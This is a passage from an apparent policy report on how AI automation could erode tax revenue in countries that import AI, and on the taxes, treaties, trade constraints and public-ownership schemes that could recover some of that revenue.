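The model assumes that everybody who loses a task finds other work, so it probably understates the loss. It also assumes that pensions and other benefits grow as fast as the economy, which has the opposite effect. Bastani and colleagues calculate that if governments raised benefits only in line with prices, spending on them would fall by about 2% of output in the main scenario. That would offset much of the damage, but pensioners would get a shrinking share of national income.

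Countries that tax labour much more heavily than capital have the most to lose. The gap between the two rates is 24 to 29 percentage points in Slovakia, Greece, Estonia and Italy, but about seven in the Netherlands and Luxembourg. With domestic owners, the same automation raises the deficit by 1.43% of output in Slovakia and 0.41% in Luxembourg.

All these scenarios stop far short of full automation, but the same tax rates can be used to estimate roughly how full automation would affect revenue. European workers now receive about 52% of output and capital owners the rest, so taxes of 37% on wages and 20% on capital income raise about 29% of output. If the labour share fell to 9%, as in the earlier example of full automation, the same taxes would raise about 21%. If foreigners also owned half of the capital and paid no tax on the income from it, revenue would fall to about 12% of output.

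A smaller share of a much larger economy can still be more money. In this example, revenue would return to its old level once output reached about 2.3 times its original size. That would take five years at the 18% annual growth in Korinek and Suh's simulations, but almost 25 years at the 3.5% that economists expect after rapid AI progress. Even then, the government would have to use this revenue to support most of the population as well as fund schools and hospitals.

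### Countries that tax spending more than wages

Governments in low-income countries rely less on wage taxes and more on consumption taxes, because so many people work informally. They also collect less overall. African governments raise an average of 16.5% of GDP in tax, compared with 34.1% in the OECD, according to *When the rules break*, an essay by the consultancy Africa Practice.

If a shop in Lilongwe replaces an unregistered bookkeeper with a chatbot, Malawi loses no income tax. It loses the tax on what the bookkeeper would have bought, but gets some of this back if the shopkeeper spends the saving locally. The rent would also be smaller at first. If mental work produced a fifth of a country's output, a rent of a quarter of that work's value would be 5% of output, compared with Wossnig's figure of 13% for Britain.

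The income tax these countries collect is less secure. Much of it comes from a fairly small number of people with formal jobs, including staff at banks, telephone companies and other large firms. AI could do many of those jobs sooner than it could harvest crops. A few thousand redundancies in the capital could then noticeably reduce income tax revenue, even if most of the country's workers kept their jobs.

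Revenue from consumption taxes depends on how much people have to spend, including money from remittances. If remittances to Honduras fell by a fifth, families would have less to spend, by about 5% of GDP. With a 15% sales tax on all of that spending, the government would lose revenue worth 0.75% of GDP, even if no employer in Honduras had bought any AI.

Africa Practice argues that African governments could design new taxes for an automated economy from the start, an advantage over rich countries, which have more pension promises and more entrenched tax systems. African governments have this freedom partly because they have never had much revenue.

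## Which taxes can reach the income from imported AI

The law firm in Leeds pays its American developer £25,000 a year, of which £15,000 is AI rent. To collect any of that rent, Britain needs a source tax, which applies where income arises, wherever the owner lives. A residence tax applies where the owner lives, so Britain cannot charge one to shareholders in California. But many source taxes also fail to reach the rent, because they fall on profits or machines that the developer can keep in another country.

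### Four policies in the same economy

Wossnig compares several taxes in the simulated version of Britain, where the foreign developer's rent is about 13% of output. The results are for the period after automation has run its course:

| Policy | Revenue as a share of output | Foreign share of the capital stock |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on the rent | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
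| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% withholding tax on the rent, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

The revenue from each tax depends on how much income it covers. The figures imply that robots earn about 10% of output, so a 15% tax on them raises 1.5% of output. AI revenue is about 37% of output, and the rent within it is about 13% of output, so a 10% levy on AI revenue raises nearly as much as a 30% tax on the rent.

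These taxes reduce foreign ownership because they leave the developer's owners with less rent to spend on British assets. The withholding tax slows those purchases the most because it falls entirely on the rent, and residents receive the revenue and can save some of it. The levy also falls on what AI equipment earns, and residents own some of that equipment.

The policies rank in the same order when Wossnig varies the rent from 10% to 40% of the value of mental work. But the revenue column also depends on the tax rates chosen. A robot tax of 37% would raise as much as the levy if firms kept the same number of robots, though it would still not tax the developer's rent.

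None of these taxes comes close to replacing the revenue that full automation could remove. In the earlier European example, revenue fell from 29% of output to 12%. A levy raising 3.7% of output would make up less than a quarter of that loss.

### Profits, robots and data centres

A corporate tax falls on the profit a company records in a country, so it misses a developer that records its profit abroad. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, suggest corporate tax as a way to reach monopoly profits in AI. They would let companies deduct interest and the wear on their equipment, so that the tax applies only to profit above an ordinary return on investment. That could work well in the United States, but Britain could use the same design only if the developer had taxable profits in Britain.

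A robot tax falls on the firm that owns or operates the machines. It is hard to avoid because warehouse robots have to be where the warehouse is, although the firm could close the warehouse and serve its customers from abroad. The larger problem is that competition leaves robot owners little more than the return they need to keep investing, so taxing that return means fewer robots and lower output.

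In Wossnig's model, a tax on robot hardware hardly slows foreign purchases of British assets if the software that controls the robots also earns a rent, but a levy on the software fee works as well as it does for office AI.

The best argument for a robot tax is its effect on invention rather than the revenue it raises. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, describe work by Korinek and Stiglitz in which taxes on machines that replace workers encourage inventors to develop tools that help workers instead. Steering invention this way stops being useful once human labour has lost most of its value. The argument is also weaker for an importing country, because a robot tax in Portugal would have little influence on what engineers in California or Shenzhen choose to invent.

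A compute tax falls on the owners of chips and data centres, so a developer can escape it by serving its British customers from data centres in Oregon. In Wossnig's simulation, moving 80% of the computing abroad makes no difference to long-run tax revenue, because competition has already removed the profit from owning servers. Keeping the servers at home raises somewhat more revenue while AI is still spreading and computing capacity is scarce.

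Many proposed AI taxes suit the United States much better than the countries that import its AI. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options for American governments, and the first ten fall on data-centre operators, their investors and cloud providers. They include taxes on data centres' buildings, electricity and emissions, and a fee for the water they use. A country with few data centres could collect little from most of these.

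A compute tax could even help the foreign developer. If a data centre in Manchester runs an open-weight model for the law firm, its operator has to pay the tax, while a developer running a closed model in Oregon does not. The tax would make Britain's cheapest alternative to the foreign service more expensive.

### Taxing AI revenue and licence fees

A digital services tax falls on what a company earns from users in a country, whether or not it has an office there. Its main advantage is that companies can't move their customers abroad as easily as their profits. Wossnig's 10% levy works in a similar way and raises revenue equal to 3.7% of output, wherever the servers are.

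Britain's existing digital services tax takes 2% of gross revenue, while Wossnig's 10% levy applies to AI value added, meaning revenue minus what the supplier spends on goods and services from other firms, so their rates are not directly comparable. Suppose the developer spends £5,000 of the £25,000 fee on electricity and other purchases. A 10% levy on the remaining £20,000 would be £2,000, while a 2% tax on the whole fee would be £500. The levy would be four times as large as the tax, although its rate is five times as high. The levy is also simulated for an economy in which AI does nearly all mental work, so the figure of 3.7% of output cannot be used to estimate what the British tax could raise from AI now.

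With a withholding tax, the law firm deducts the tax before it sends the fee abroad, so the government only has to deal with a firm in Leeds. But the firm can't tell how much of its fee is rent. Wossnig's 30% tax on the £15,000 of rent would raise £4,500. An 18% tax on the whole £25,000 fee would raise the same amount, while a 30% tax on the whole fee would take £7,500, or half the rent. Tax treaties usually cap such rates well below 30%.

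Who bears a tax on the developer's revenue depends on competition. If the law firm's next-best option also costs £25,000, the developer cannot raise its price, so the tax comes out of the developer's rent. If competition has already cut the fee to the £10,000 it costs to provide the service, the developer has no rent to tax. With a 10% tax on revenue, it would have to charge about £11,100 to cover its costs, and the law firm would pay the difference. Taxes on revenue also fall on developers that are losing money, which is one of the main criticisms of digital services taxes.

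A developer can still avoid tax by changing where it records the sale. If the law firm belongs to an international group, the group's Luxembourg office could buy AI for every office and bill the Leeds firm for administrative support. The payment would then no longer look like British AI revenue. Wossnig simulates an owner that shifts part of its rent in this way when Britain charges both a levy and a withholding tax. As the owner gets better at avoiding tax, revenue falls from 7.6% of output to 5.3%, and the foreign share of the capital stock rises from 34% to 48%.

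Britain therefore loses about 30% of the revenue to profit shifting in this example, which is serious but still leaves most of it. Tax authorities could reduce the loss by basing the levy on where people use the AI and by challenging the prices that companies in the same group charge each other. Poorer countries have fewer specialists for such disputes, so they would probably lose more.

### What taxing the rent could cost

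The results so far assume that taxes do not change how much AI developers supply. Wossnig also tests the case where developers supply less when they keep less of the rent. Output then falls to as little as 78% of its untaxed level, while revenue stays at about the same share of this smaller output.

A loss that large would leave the country worse off than not taxing the rent at all. In an economy the size of Britain's, 22% of output is £660 billion a year, more than the entire £390 billion rent.

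The loss would probably be smaller than that. In Wossnig's model, any lasting fall in output reduces investment, which lowers output further, and Wossnig had to cap this effect to keep it believable. After a £2,500 tax, the developer in the Leeds example would still receive £22,500 for a service that costs £10,000 to provide, so it would lose money by withdrawing from Britain.

However, the developer may need some of the apparent rent to recover what it spent creating the model. A single importing country is too small a part of the market to affect how much developers spend on research, but if every importing country taxed AI heavily, developers might well build less capable models. This is a reason for moderate rates, and for lower ones while developers are still losing money.

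In Wossnig's simulation, revenue keeps rising as the levy increases from zero to 40%, although it is 5–25% lower than it would be if developers did not react. Because the simulation caps lost output, it cannot show whether revenue would eventually fall.

### Taxing tokens

AI models process text in short pieces called tokens, often a word or part of a word, and many developers charge customers by the token. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (March 2026) argue that researchers should give priority to studying taxes on tokens. Their main claims are that governments could enforce such a tax using records of computing, and that the revenue would go to the country where people use the AI. If a developer charges a customer in Argentina $100, a 10% token tax would give Argentina $10 even if the model runs in Texas.

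An American bill would tax AI tokens and spend the revenue on construction, child care and elder care, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). In Britain, an influential think tank has raised the idea of a token tax, according to *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (McElroy, 2026).

The investor Mark Cuban proposed a charge on each token. In a reply that Wossnig summarises, Dave Friedman argues that a token is an accounting unit and does not measure value. A thousand tokens might contain a birthday poem or the design of a profitable drug. Developers also decide how their models divide up text, so they could lower their tax by using fewer, longer tokens.

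Friedman's third objection is that the price of a token has fallen roughly two-hundredfold a year. Suppose a million tokens cost $10 and the government taxes them $1, or 10%. A year later the same tokens cost five cents, and the $1 tax is twenty times the price. If the government cuts the tax to keep it at 10%, it collects half a cent per million.

These objections are strong against a fixed charge per token, but much weaker against the percentage of the customer's bill that Irwin and colleagues propose. Such a tax adjusts automatically when prices fall, and a developer gains nothing by changing how it counts tokens if the bill stays the same. It is in effect a tax on AI revenue, similar to the 3% levy suggested by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

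Irwin and colleagues sometimes defend the fixed charge instead. They argue that a token tax is steadier than a tax on computing operations, because a developer might halve the computing needed for the same thousand tokens. A fixed charge on those tokens would still raise the same amount. But a 10% tax on the bill would raise less if the developer passed the saving on to customers, as would a tax on computing.

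Much of Irwin and colleagues' plan deals with developers that misreport tokens. First, the cloud company that runs the model would count them independently. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount for each type of model, as Norway has done to limit tax evasion. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model produced its answers. Irwin and colleagues say the first two methods are still unsolved problems, which leaves only the audits, the most intrusive of the three. They also want the standard amounts to vary by language, because the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another.

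An importing country would have trouble with all three methods, since the cloud company and the model are often both abroad. It could mostly do without them if it taxed the bill, because the law firm already keeps its invoices to deduct them from its taxable profit.

Companies can also avoid a tax on tokens by running open-weight models on their own machines, since they then buy no tokens. Irwin and colleagues treat this as a central problem and suggest an international register of advanced chips. How much it matters depends on the purpose of the tax. If Britain wants a share of foreign rent, it loses nothing when the law firm runs a free model, because there is no rent to share. If it wants to replace the tax on the clerk's wage, open-weight models do matter, because Britain loses that revenue whichever model replaces her.

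Friedman and the technology entrepreneur Palmer Luckey also argue that a token tax would drive customers to foreign models. This is a reasonable worry for the United States if it taxes only American developers. As Wossnig points out, it matters much less for an importing country that taxes all AI used within its borders, because American and Chinese suppliers would then pay the same rate.

### Consumption first, capital later

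Irwin and colleagues would tax only final users, such as someone who subscribes to a chatbot at home, so the law firm in Leeds would not pay the tax. Irwin and colleagues take the exemption for businesses from Korinek and Lockwood, who work out how a government should raise money as labour becomes less important.

Korinek and Lockwood start from the most that a tax on wages could ever raise. As a share of output, it is

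(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when the tax takes more of their pay. Suppose ε is 0.5. With a labour share of 60%, the limit is 46% of output. With a labour share of 9%, it is under 9%, and reaching it would take a tax rate of 96%.

In the first of the two stages, when machines do most of the work but people still do most of the consuming, governments should rely mainly on consumption taxes such as VAT. A constant consumption tax works like a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth. At a rate of 25%, someone with £100,000 of savings can buy goods worth £80,000 before tax and pays £20,000 in tax, a fifth of the savings. The rate is the same whether the saver spends now or in ten years, so the tax does not discourage saving.

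Korinek and Lockwood would also tax rents in this stage, but mostly not the ordinary return on capital. They would exempt AI that businesses use, because taxing it would discourage useful investment. The tax could also build up along the chain of production, with each firm passing on the tax its suppliers had paid.

In the second stage, AI systems use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption, such as building more data centres. Their owners may already have everything they want to buy. Governments would then have to tax AI capital directly. In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% of the capital a year. A higher rate gives people more now but leaves less capital to grow. With a different assumption about how willing people are to postpone consumption, the best rate is about 11%.

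The model does not include foreign owners, which affects much of the advice. A consumption tax is fair to workers in the first stage because rich AI owners pay it when they spend their wealth. The United States could collect it from many of these owners, at least through state sales taxes, but Britain could not, because most of the developer's shareholders spend their money abroad.

Britain could still raise a lot of money by taxing consumption, but its own residents would pay nearly all of it. If residents spent two-thirds of output, replacing the 17 points of lost revenue in the European example would take an extra consumption tax of about 26%. Payments to poorer households could offset their burden but would use up some of the revenue. People could avoid part of the tax by buying from informal traders, which is already common in low-income countries.

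The exemption for businesses also has a different effect in an importing country. If the developer is American, the rent it earns from American law firms stays in the United States, where the government can tax it later as profit or spending. If Britain exempts the fee a Leeds law firm pays, it may never get another chance to tax the rent. In *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, published in Chicago Booth Review, the economist Raghuram Rajan argues for taxing the tokens that firms use, since American employers pay social security contributions for a worker but not for AI. He would start with a low rate and raise it gradually. He warns that payments to foreign suppliers are harder to track than those to domestic ones.

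Rajan's approach suits an importing country better, provided developers earn a substantial rent. Otherwise, the tax would mostly raise costs for local firms, and Korinek and Lockwood's objection would apply in full.

The second stage depends even more on hosting the data centres and robots. Britain could tax those on its territory at 4% a year, but the owner could build the next ones in Texas. Korinek and Lockwood say that countries will need to coordinate because AI services cross borders so easily, and suggest that the leading AI nations could lead this effort. Those nations would have no obvious reason to design rules that gave more of the revenue to the countries that buy their AI.

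### Wealth, land and minerals

A wealth tax normally falls on everything that a country's residents own, and it can greatly reduce inequality among them. In a simpler version of Wossnig's model, without a foreign AI rent, a 2% annual tax lowers the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to 0.15. Wossnig regards this reduction as an upper limit, because the model lets the government take over shares without affecting their price. Owners also move about 2% of their wealth abroad for each percentage point of tax.

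The tax cannot reach the AI model itself if the owner is foreign. Wossnig estimates that the right to collect the rent from Britain would be worth about 2.2 years of British output, or £6.6 trillion in an economy of £3 trillion. No British resident would report any of that value on a tax return. Source taxes on the rent would lower the value of the right to as little as 1.3 years of output, because a buyer would pay less for an asset whose income Britain taxed.

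Land is much easier to reach because it cannot move, and taxing it does not reduce the supply. The owner pays wherever they live, so the tax would also apply to developers' shareholders who had used their profits from AI to buy property in London. To avoid discouraging investment, the tax has to fall only on the value of the site, because taxing buildings as well would make some of them unprofitable to put up.

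Korinek and Lockwood apply the same reasoning to mineral deposits, radio frequencies and satellite orbits. They expect such taxes to raise only limited revenue today, but the taxes become more valuable as labour's share of income falls. Korinek and Suh's extended model, for example, assumes that 10% of national income goes to a fixed resource such as land. A government that took half of this would collect 5% of output, more than Wossnig's levy on AI revenue raises.

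Minerals are less suited to heavy taxation, since companies spend money looking for new deposits and will look less if they expect to keep little of the profit. Mining companies can also shift profit abroad by selling ore below the market price to a sister company there. A government can limit this by charging a royalty based on the world price of the metal and the number of tonnes that leave the mine.

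Taxes on land and minerals do not reach the income that foreign developers earn from AI, so they replace lost revenue only where automation has made land or minerals valuable. Chile and Zambia have copper that data centres and robots would need. Bangladesh has few minerals, and if its garment factories closed, the land under them could fall in value just as the government lost its other revenue.

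## How treaties and trade pressure limit those taxes

Even a well-designed tax on foreign AI can violate a country's existing agreements. Most large economies have signed bilateral tax treaties that restrict how they tax each other's companies. Some countries have also agreed in trade deals with the United States not to single out American technology firms.

*The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) traces tax treaties to the League of Nations, which published the first models in 1928 to stop two countries from taxing the same income. Under most such treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a permanent establishment there, such as an office or a factory, and having customers there is not enough. *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights* (Saadoun, 2026) gives the example of Facebook, which has about 65 million users in Bangladesh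 but no office there.

A separate rule for licence fees caps the withholding tax that the customer's country can charge. The OECD's model treaty sets the cap at zero, and the UN's model lets the two countries negotiate it.

### The Leeds fee with and without a treaty

Suppose Britain introduced an 18% withholding tax on AI fees. What it could collect on the law firm's £25,000 would depend on the treaty and on whether the firm was buying a service or a licence to use software:

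| | Fee for a service | Licence fee |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | £4,500 | £4,500 |
| Treaty with a 10% cap on licence fees | £0 | £2,500 |
| Britain's actual treaty with the United States | £0 | £0 |

Under the tax treaty between Britain and the United States, Britain cannot tax the income an American AI developer earns from British customers if the developer has no permanent establishment in Britain. If the customers pay a service fee, it counts as business profit, which Britain can tax only when the developer has such an establishment. If they pay a licence fee, only the United States can tax it.

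The developer would also prefer a treaty. If the United States taxed the developer's £15,000 profit at 21%, the developer would owe £3,150 at home on top of the £4,500 in Britain, for a total of just over half the profit. A foreign tax credit, which subtracts tax paid abroad from the tax due at home, would reduce the total to £4,500, and the United States would collect nothing. But most of the main exporting countries do not give this credit for remote services unless a treaty requires it, according to *The UN Tax Convention draft protocol on cross-border services* (2026), an analysis by the tax research centre ICTD.

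Treaties restrict rich countries much more than poor ones. ICTD calculates that treaties cover 81% of the world's imports of services, but only 11% of low-income countries' imports of services. Malawi and its neighbours may therefore be free to tax a payment that Britain cannot, if they can find the payment and collect the tax.

### A UN treaty that would tax services where the customer is

The UN is negotiating a convention on international tax cooperation, with a protocol on cross-border services that could change the result in Leeds. African governments, led by Nigeria, started the process in 2022. Only eight countries voted against the convention's terms of reference, but they included the United States, Britain and Japan. The United States left the talks in February 2025.

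Under the draft protocol of July 2026, a country could tax fees for services sold from abroad even if the seller had no office or staff there. EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026) describes a special category for automated digital services, which need little human involvement from the supplier. The examples include cloud computing, so AI services would probably qualify. PwC's *UN tax negotiations move from concepts to treaty text* (2026) reports that developing countries at the August session in New York still wanted the text to name AI services.

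The draft leaves the maximum tax rates blank. It would also let a company choose to pay tax on profit instead of on the whole fee, which could matter as much as the rate. The formula for this in the UN's existing model treaty lets the customer's country tax 30% of the profit on local sales. In the Leeds example, that would be 30% of £15,000, or £4,500. With corporation tax at 25%, Britain would collect £1,125, a quarter of what the 18% withholding tax would raise.

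A developer with no profit would choose this option and pay nothing, as OpenAI presumably would today. The draft replaces the 30% formula with a "reasonable allocation" of profit, which is even easier to exploit. ICTD points out that this wording does not refer to the profit of the whole multinational group, so a group could leave very little profit in the subsidiary that signs the contracts. IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026) reports that Kenya, France and Switzerland criticised the rule in August, so it will probably change.

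The most important dispute is over how the protocol would affect existing treaties. If it applied only where two countries had no treaty, it would cover less than a fifth of trade in services. Many European countries want to choose which of their treaties it would change. China, which is also a host country, wants flexibility too. The African Group and India want the main rules to apply to everyone who joins. The July draft of the convention itself would require a country to negotiate in good faith if a treaty partner asked to bring an old treaty into line, but would not require it to agree.

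Campaigners worry that the drafts could entrench the current system. More than 100 civil society groups and trade unions have asked for a clause to keep later reforms possible, according to Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026).

As of 5 December 2026, negotiators were meeting in Nairobi for the sixth of nine planned sessions. They are due to send final texts to the UN General Assembly in September 2027. IISD reports that if the negotiators fail to reach consensus, a majority can decide, so a few rich countries cannot veto the protocol. But those countries can refuse to sign it, and a treaty binds only the countries that join. The United States has said it will reject the outcome. Its treaty with Britain would then stay unchanged, even if Britain signed.

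### What remains of the OECD agreements

More than 135 countries agreed on a different reform through the OECD in 2021. The first part, known as Pillar One, would let the countries where customers are located tax some of the profit of the largest multinationals. It would divide a quarter of these companies' profit above 10% of revenue among those countries according to sales.

Suppose a developer has $100 billion in revenue and $30 billion in profit, and makes 5% of its sales in Britain. Under Pillar One, customers' countries could tax $5 billion of the $20 billion in profit above 10% of revenue. Britain's 5% share would be $250 million, which would raise $62.5 million at a 25% tax rate. A 2% digital services tax on the developer's $5 billion of British revenue would raise $100 million. If profit fell to $8 billion on the same revenue, Pillar One would raise nothing, but the digital services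 tax would still raise $100 million. Countries that joined Pillar One would have had to give up their digital services taxes.

Pillar One has stalled, mainly because of American objections, and governments are now discussing how to resume talks. In May, Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026) reported that the G7 countries hoped to reach a "shared understanding" of the problem by the end of 2026. Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that participating countries have since asked the OECD to plan further work. None of this yet gives an importing country a right to tax.

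The second part, a 15% global minimum tax on large multinationals, is in force in many countries. If the developer records its £15,000 profit in a country that taxes it at 5%, the minimum tax adds another £1,500. That country can collect the money first. If it does not, the parent company's home country can, and if that country does not either, other countries where the group operates can.

In January 2026 the OECD announced a package that exempts groups with an American parent company from top-up taxes that other countries charge on profit recorded outside their borders. The reasoning was that American law already taxes these groups heavily enough, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026). A country can still charge a top-up tax on profit that an American group records within its borders, the accounting firm Grant Thornton notes.

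The minimum tax helps the countries where multinationals record their profit. Ireland expects its 15% rate to bring in €5 billion next year, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). If the law firm in Leeds buys its AI from an Irish subsidiary, any revenue from the minimum tax goes to Ireland rather than the UK.

### Digital services taxes and American tariffs

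Governments designed digital services taxes partly to avoid the treaties' limits. They argue that treaties covering income taxes do not apply because these taxes fall on revenue. The United States has responded by threatening tariffs rather than by using tax law.

In June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, Canada announced that it would repeal its 3% tax, after President Trump had broken off trade talks over it. India had already abolished its 6% levy on online advertising in April. Britain kept its 2% tax in its May trade deal with the United States, and France, Italy and Spain still had theirs at the end of the year.

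A country that depends on exports to the United States has more to lose. Suppose that each year it raises $20 million from a digital tax and sells $2 billion of clothes to American customers. A 1% tariff on those clothes would cost the exporters and their customers as much as the tax raises.

The American objections have some basis. The Office of the US Trade Representative investigated several of these taxes between 2019 and 2021 and concluded that they discriminated against American firms. France's tax, for instance, applies only to companies with at least €750 million of worldwide revenue from the taxed services and €25 million in France, and most of the companies above those thresholds are American.

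The trade office also objected that the taxes fall on revenue instead of profit. A 3% tax on revenue takes 30% of a company's profit if its margin is 10%, but 6% if its margin is 50%. Many developed countries make the same objection to the withholding taxes in the UN protocol.

Importing countries reply that their thresholds apply to firms of every nationality, and that they tax revenue because the firms record their profit elsewhere. Saadoun cites an analysis of six American technology giants, which earned nearly half of their revenue abroad between 2015 and 2024 but attributed only 30% of their reported taxes to foreign governments. The gap does not show how much tax other countries should get, since much of the research behind the products took place in the United States. But the American position is harder to defend because the United States also obstructed Pillar One, which taxes profit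 rather than revenue.

For AI, the complaint about taxing revenue is stronger than the one about discrimination, because some leading developers are losing money. A government can address much of it by lowering the tax when margins are low. Britain already lets low-margin companies use an alternative calculation, under which those making a loss on the taxed services pay nothing. Discrimination should be easier to avoid, because a tax on all AI sales would also apply to Chinese and local suppliers.

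The existing taxes mostly do not cover AI. Britain's tax applies to search engines, social media and online marketplaces, so the law firm's subscription would probably fall outside it. Extending it to AI could restart the dispute with Washington.

Trade agreements can make such an extension harder. In October 2025 Malaysia signed an agreement with the United States in which it promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies in law or in practice. If nearly all the AI sold in Malaysia were American, the United States could argue that even a neutrally worded tax broke that promise.

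The World Trade Organization's rule on electronic transmissions matters less because it covers customs duties, which fall only on imports. WTO members agreed in 1998 not to charge these duties on electronic transmissions, and in 2024 they extended the agreement until March 2026 at the latest. The countries in the CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact, have made the same promise to each other with no end date. Neither commitment stops a government from charging VAT or a general tax on AI sales to foreign and local suppliers alike.

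### A progressive global corporate tax

The Windfall Trust proposes to build on the OECD agreements with a corporate tax that rises with a company's profit. International rules would set the rate for the largest and most profitable multinationals, and each country would decide how to tax other companies. The proposal is meant to change situations like Google's, which pays more than 80% of its corporate tax in the United States, where it earns less than half of its revenue.

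The plan would raise the share of high profits that Pillar One gives to customers' countries from 25% to as much as 50%. At 50%, Britain's revenue in the earlier example would double from $62.5 million to $125 million, and other countries would lose the right to tax the extra profit allocated to Britain. The plan would also raise the global minimum tax rate, perhaps from 15% to 25%.

For an importing country, the first change matters more. A higher minimum rate would reduce the reward for shifting profit, but most of the new revenue would still go to the country where the company recorded its profit or had its headquarters. Britain would benefit only if companies then recorded more of their profit there.

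The Windfall Trust accepts that companies might split themselves up to avoid the higher rates. To prevent this, tax authorities would have to combine the profits of companies under common ownership, but combining them would not be possible if the owners sold the parts to different people. The proposal also depends on AI developers becoming very profitable, because there would be no high profits for customers' countries to share if competition kept margins below 10%.

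Politics is the larger obstacle. The United States would have to revive Pillar One and give up its exemption from the minimum tax, even though it would lose revenue to other countries. If the deal were a treaty, two-thirds of the Senate would also have to approve it. Low-tax countries would have to accept a minimum rate that removed much of their appeal to multinationals.

The Windfall Trust argues that a crisis could make this possible, as the Second World War led to the Bretton Woods financial system and COVID-19 led governments to send cash to their citizens. Neither precedent is very close, because the United States led the way in creating Bretton Woods and the COVID payments went mostly to each government's own people. Mass unemployment might equally persuade Americans to keep all the tax from American AI companies for themselves. A change of government is a more plausible route, since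 the Biden administration supported the OECD deal.

### What countries can do alone or together

VAT is the safest tax for a country to apply unilaterally. Tax treaties generally don't cover it, and the UN draft explicitly excludes it. A 20% VAT on a £20 chatbot subscription raises £4 wherever the developer is based. But a law firm can normally reclaim the VAT it pays on AI, so the tax falls on the firm's clients and captures little of the developer's economic rent.

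A country that has no treaty with the developer's home country can charge a withholding tax. African negotiators favour this method because it is simple to run, though it works best when a bank or a large firm makes the payment. If a shopkeeper in Lilongwe pays for a chatbot with a card, the card company may have to collect the tax. A country could also cancel a treaty, but it would lose the treaty's other benefits. Saadoun warns that countries that opt out typically gain only modest revenue because they struggle with enforcement.

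Countries can also still use top-up taxes on profit recorded locally and taxes on land and minerals. They could stop firms deducting AI fees from their taxable profit, too. That would raise £6,250 on the Leeds fee at a 25% rate, but the local firm would have to pay it. Many treaties forbid treating payments to foreign suppliers worse than payments to local ones.

Coalitions of countries could change the treaties. If Britain and Ireland both joined the UN protocol and agreed to apply it to each other, Britain could tax fees paid to a developer's Irish subsidiary even if the United States stayed out. The developer could respond by billing British customers directly from California, because the existing treaty between Britain and the United States would still protect those fees from British tax. If a country had no tax treaty with the United States, its own withholding tax would apply to bills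 from California.

A large group of countries would also be harder to punish. The United States can put tariffs on one small exporter at little cost to American consumers, but tariffs on 50 countries would raise prices in American shops. The group could agree on a common rate and share records of which subsidiaries were buying AI for other subsidiaries. It would still need to include some big markets, because low-income countries buy too little AI to worry the US government or the developers.

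Some changes may come through individual treaties. The Netherlands is considering whether to offer all developing countries the right to tax fees for services performed abroad, according to Law360's *Dutch Weigh Offering Source-State Service Taxes In Treaties*. That would help developing countries whose AI suppliers bill from the Netherlands, at least until those suppliers moved their billing elsewhere.

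## Public ownership of shares, funds and data centres

If automation moves income from workers to the owners of companies, a government can support its citizens by making them owners. The treaty stops Britain from taxing an American developer's profit, but the British government can still buy 1% of the developer's shares and collect 1% of what the developer pays its shareholders. As Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, shareholders receive their dividends wherever the company does business, even if it moves.

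The difficulty is getting the shares. The United States could take shares in American developers by passing a law, but Britain would have to buy them.

### Who would hold the shares

Suppose a country of ten million people has $100 billion of shares that pay 4% a year. If the government held them all in a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, it would receive $4 billion a year. Under universal basic capital, each person would own $10,000 of shares and receive $400 a year, perhaps with limits on selling the shares. A third proposal, universal basic services, would make necessities such as housing and food free, and a government could use income from a fund to pay for them. Norway uses its fund to pay for public services, while Alaska's pays residents a cash dividend.

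Trammell and Ho, who work at Epoch AI, rank these policies by how much control they give people over capital. After full automation, workers could no longer win anything by striking, and some people fear that governments would eventually stop supporting them. Shares would give citizens a legal claim to income and a vote in the company. In an extreme version, citizens could switch off some of the machines, much as workers can now refuse to work. Trammell and Ho think the fear of losing government support may be too fatalistic, since every developed country already supports large groups who do little paid work, especially the elderly.

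The argument about control is weaker for an importing country. A 1% stake would bring Britain some income from an American developer but almost no say in what the developer does.

The choice between a fund and individual shares is more practical. People with their own shares might invest badly or sell too early, and a large fund can buy into private companies that would not deal with small savers. But a future government could spend a state fund much more easily than it could take shares from millions of voters.

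Some countries could start with people's existing savings. Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger (2025), in *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income*, propose helping households in OECD countries save and invest more. They expect the largest benefits where households save little, welfare benefits are limited or the population is ageing. In countries where savings are already high, they propose letting people withdraw perhaps a third early, but only after the government has declared a long period of high unemployment. This could support a displaced worker through a year or two of retraining, but it would do little for people who earn too little to save unless the government contributed on their behalf.

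### Two American plans

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would take half the stock of the largest American AI companies in a one-time tax. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend could pay more than $1,000 to "everyone in America". According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales, including sales of data-centre services and advanced robotics. A seven-member commission would vote the shares. Companies could not escape the tax by moving abroad if their managers stayed in the United States or most of their shareholders stayed the same.

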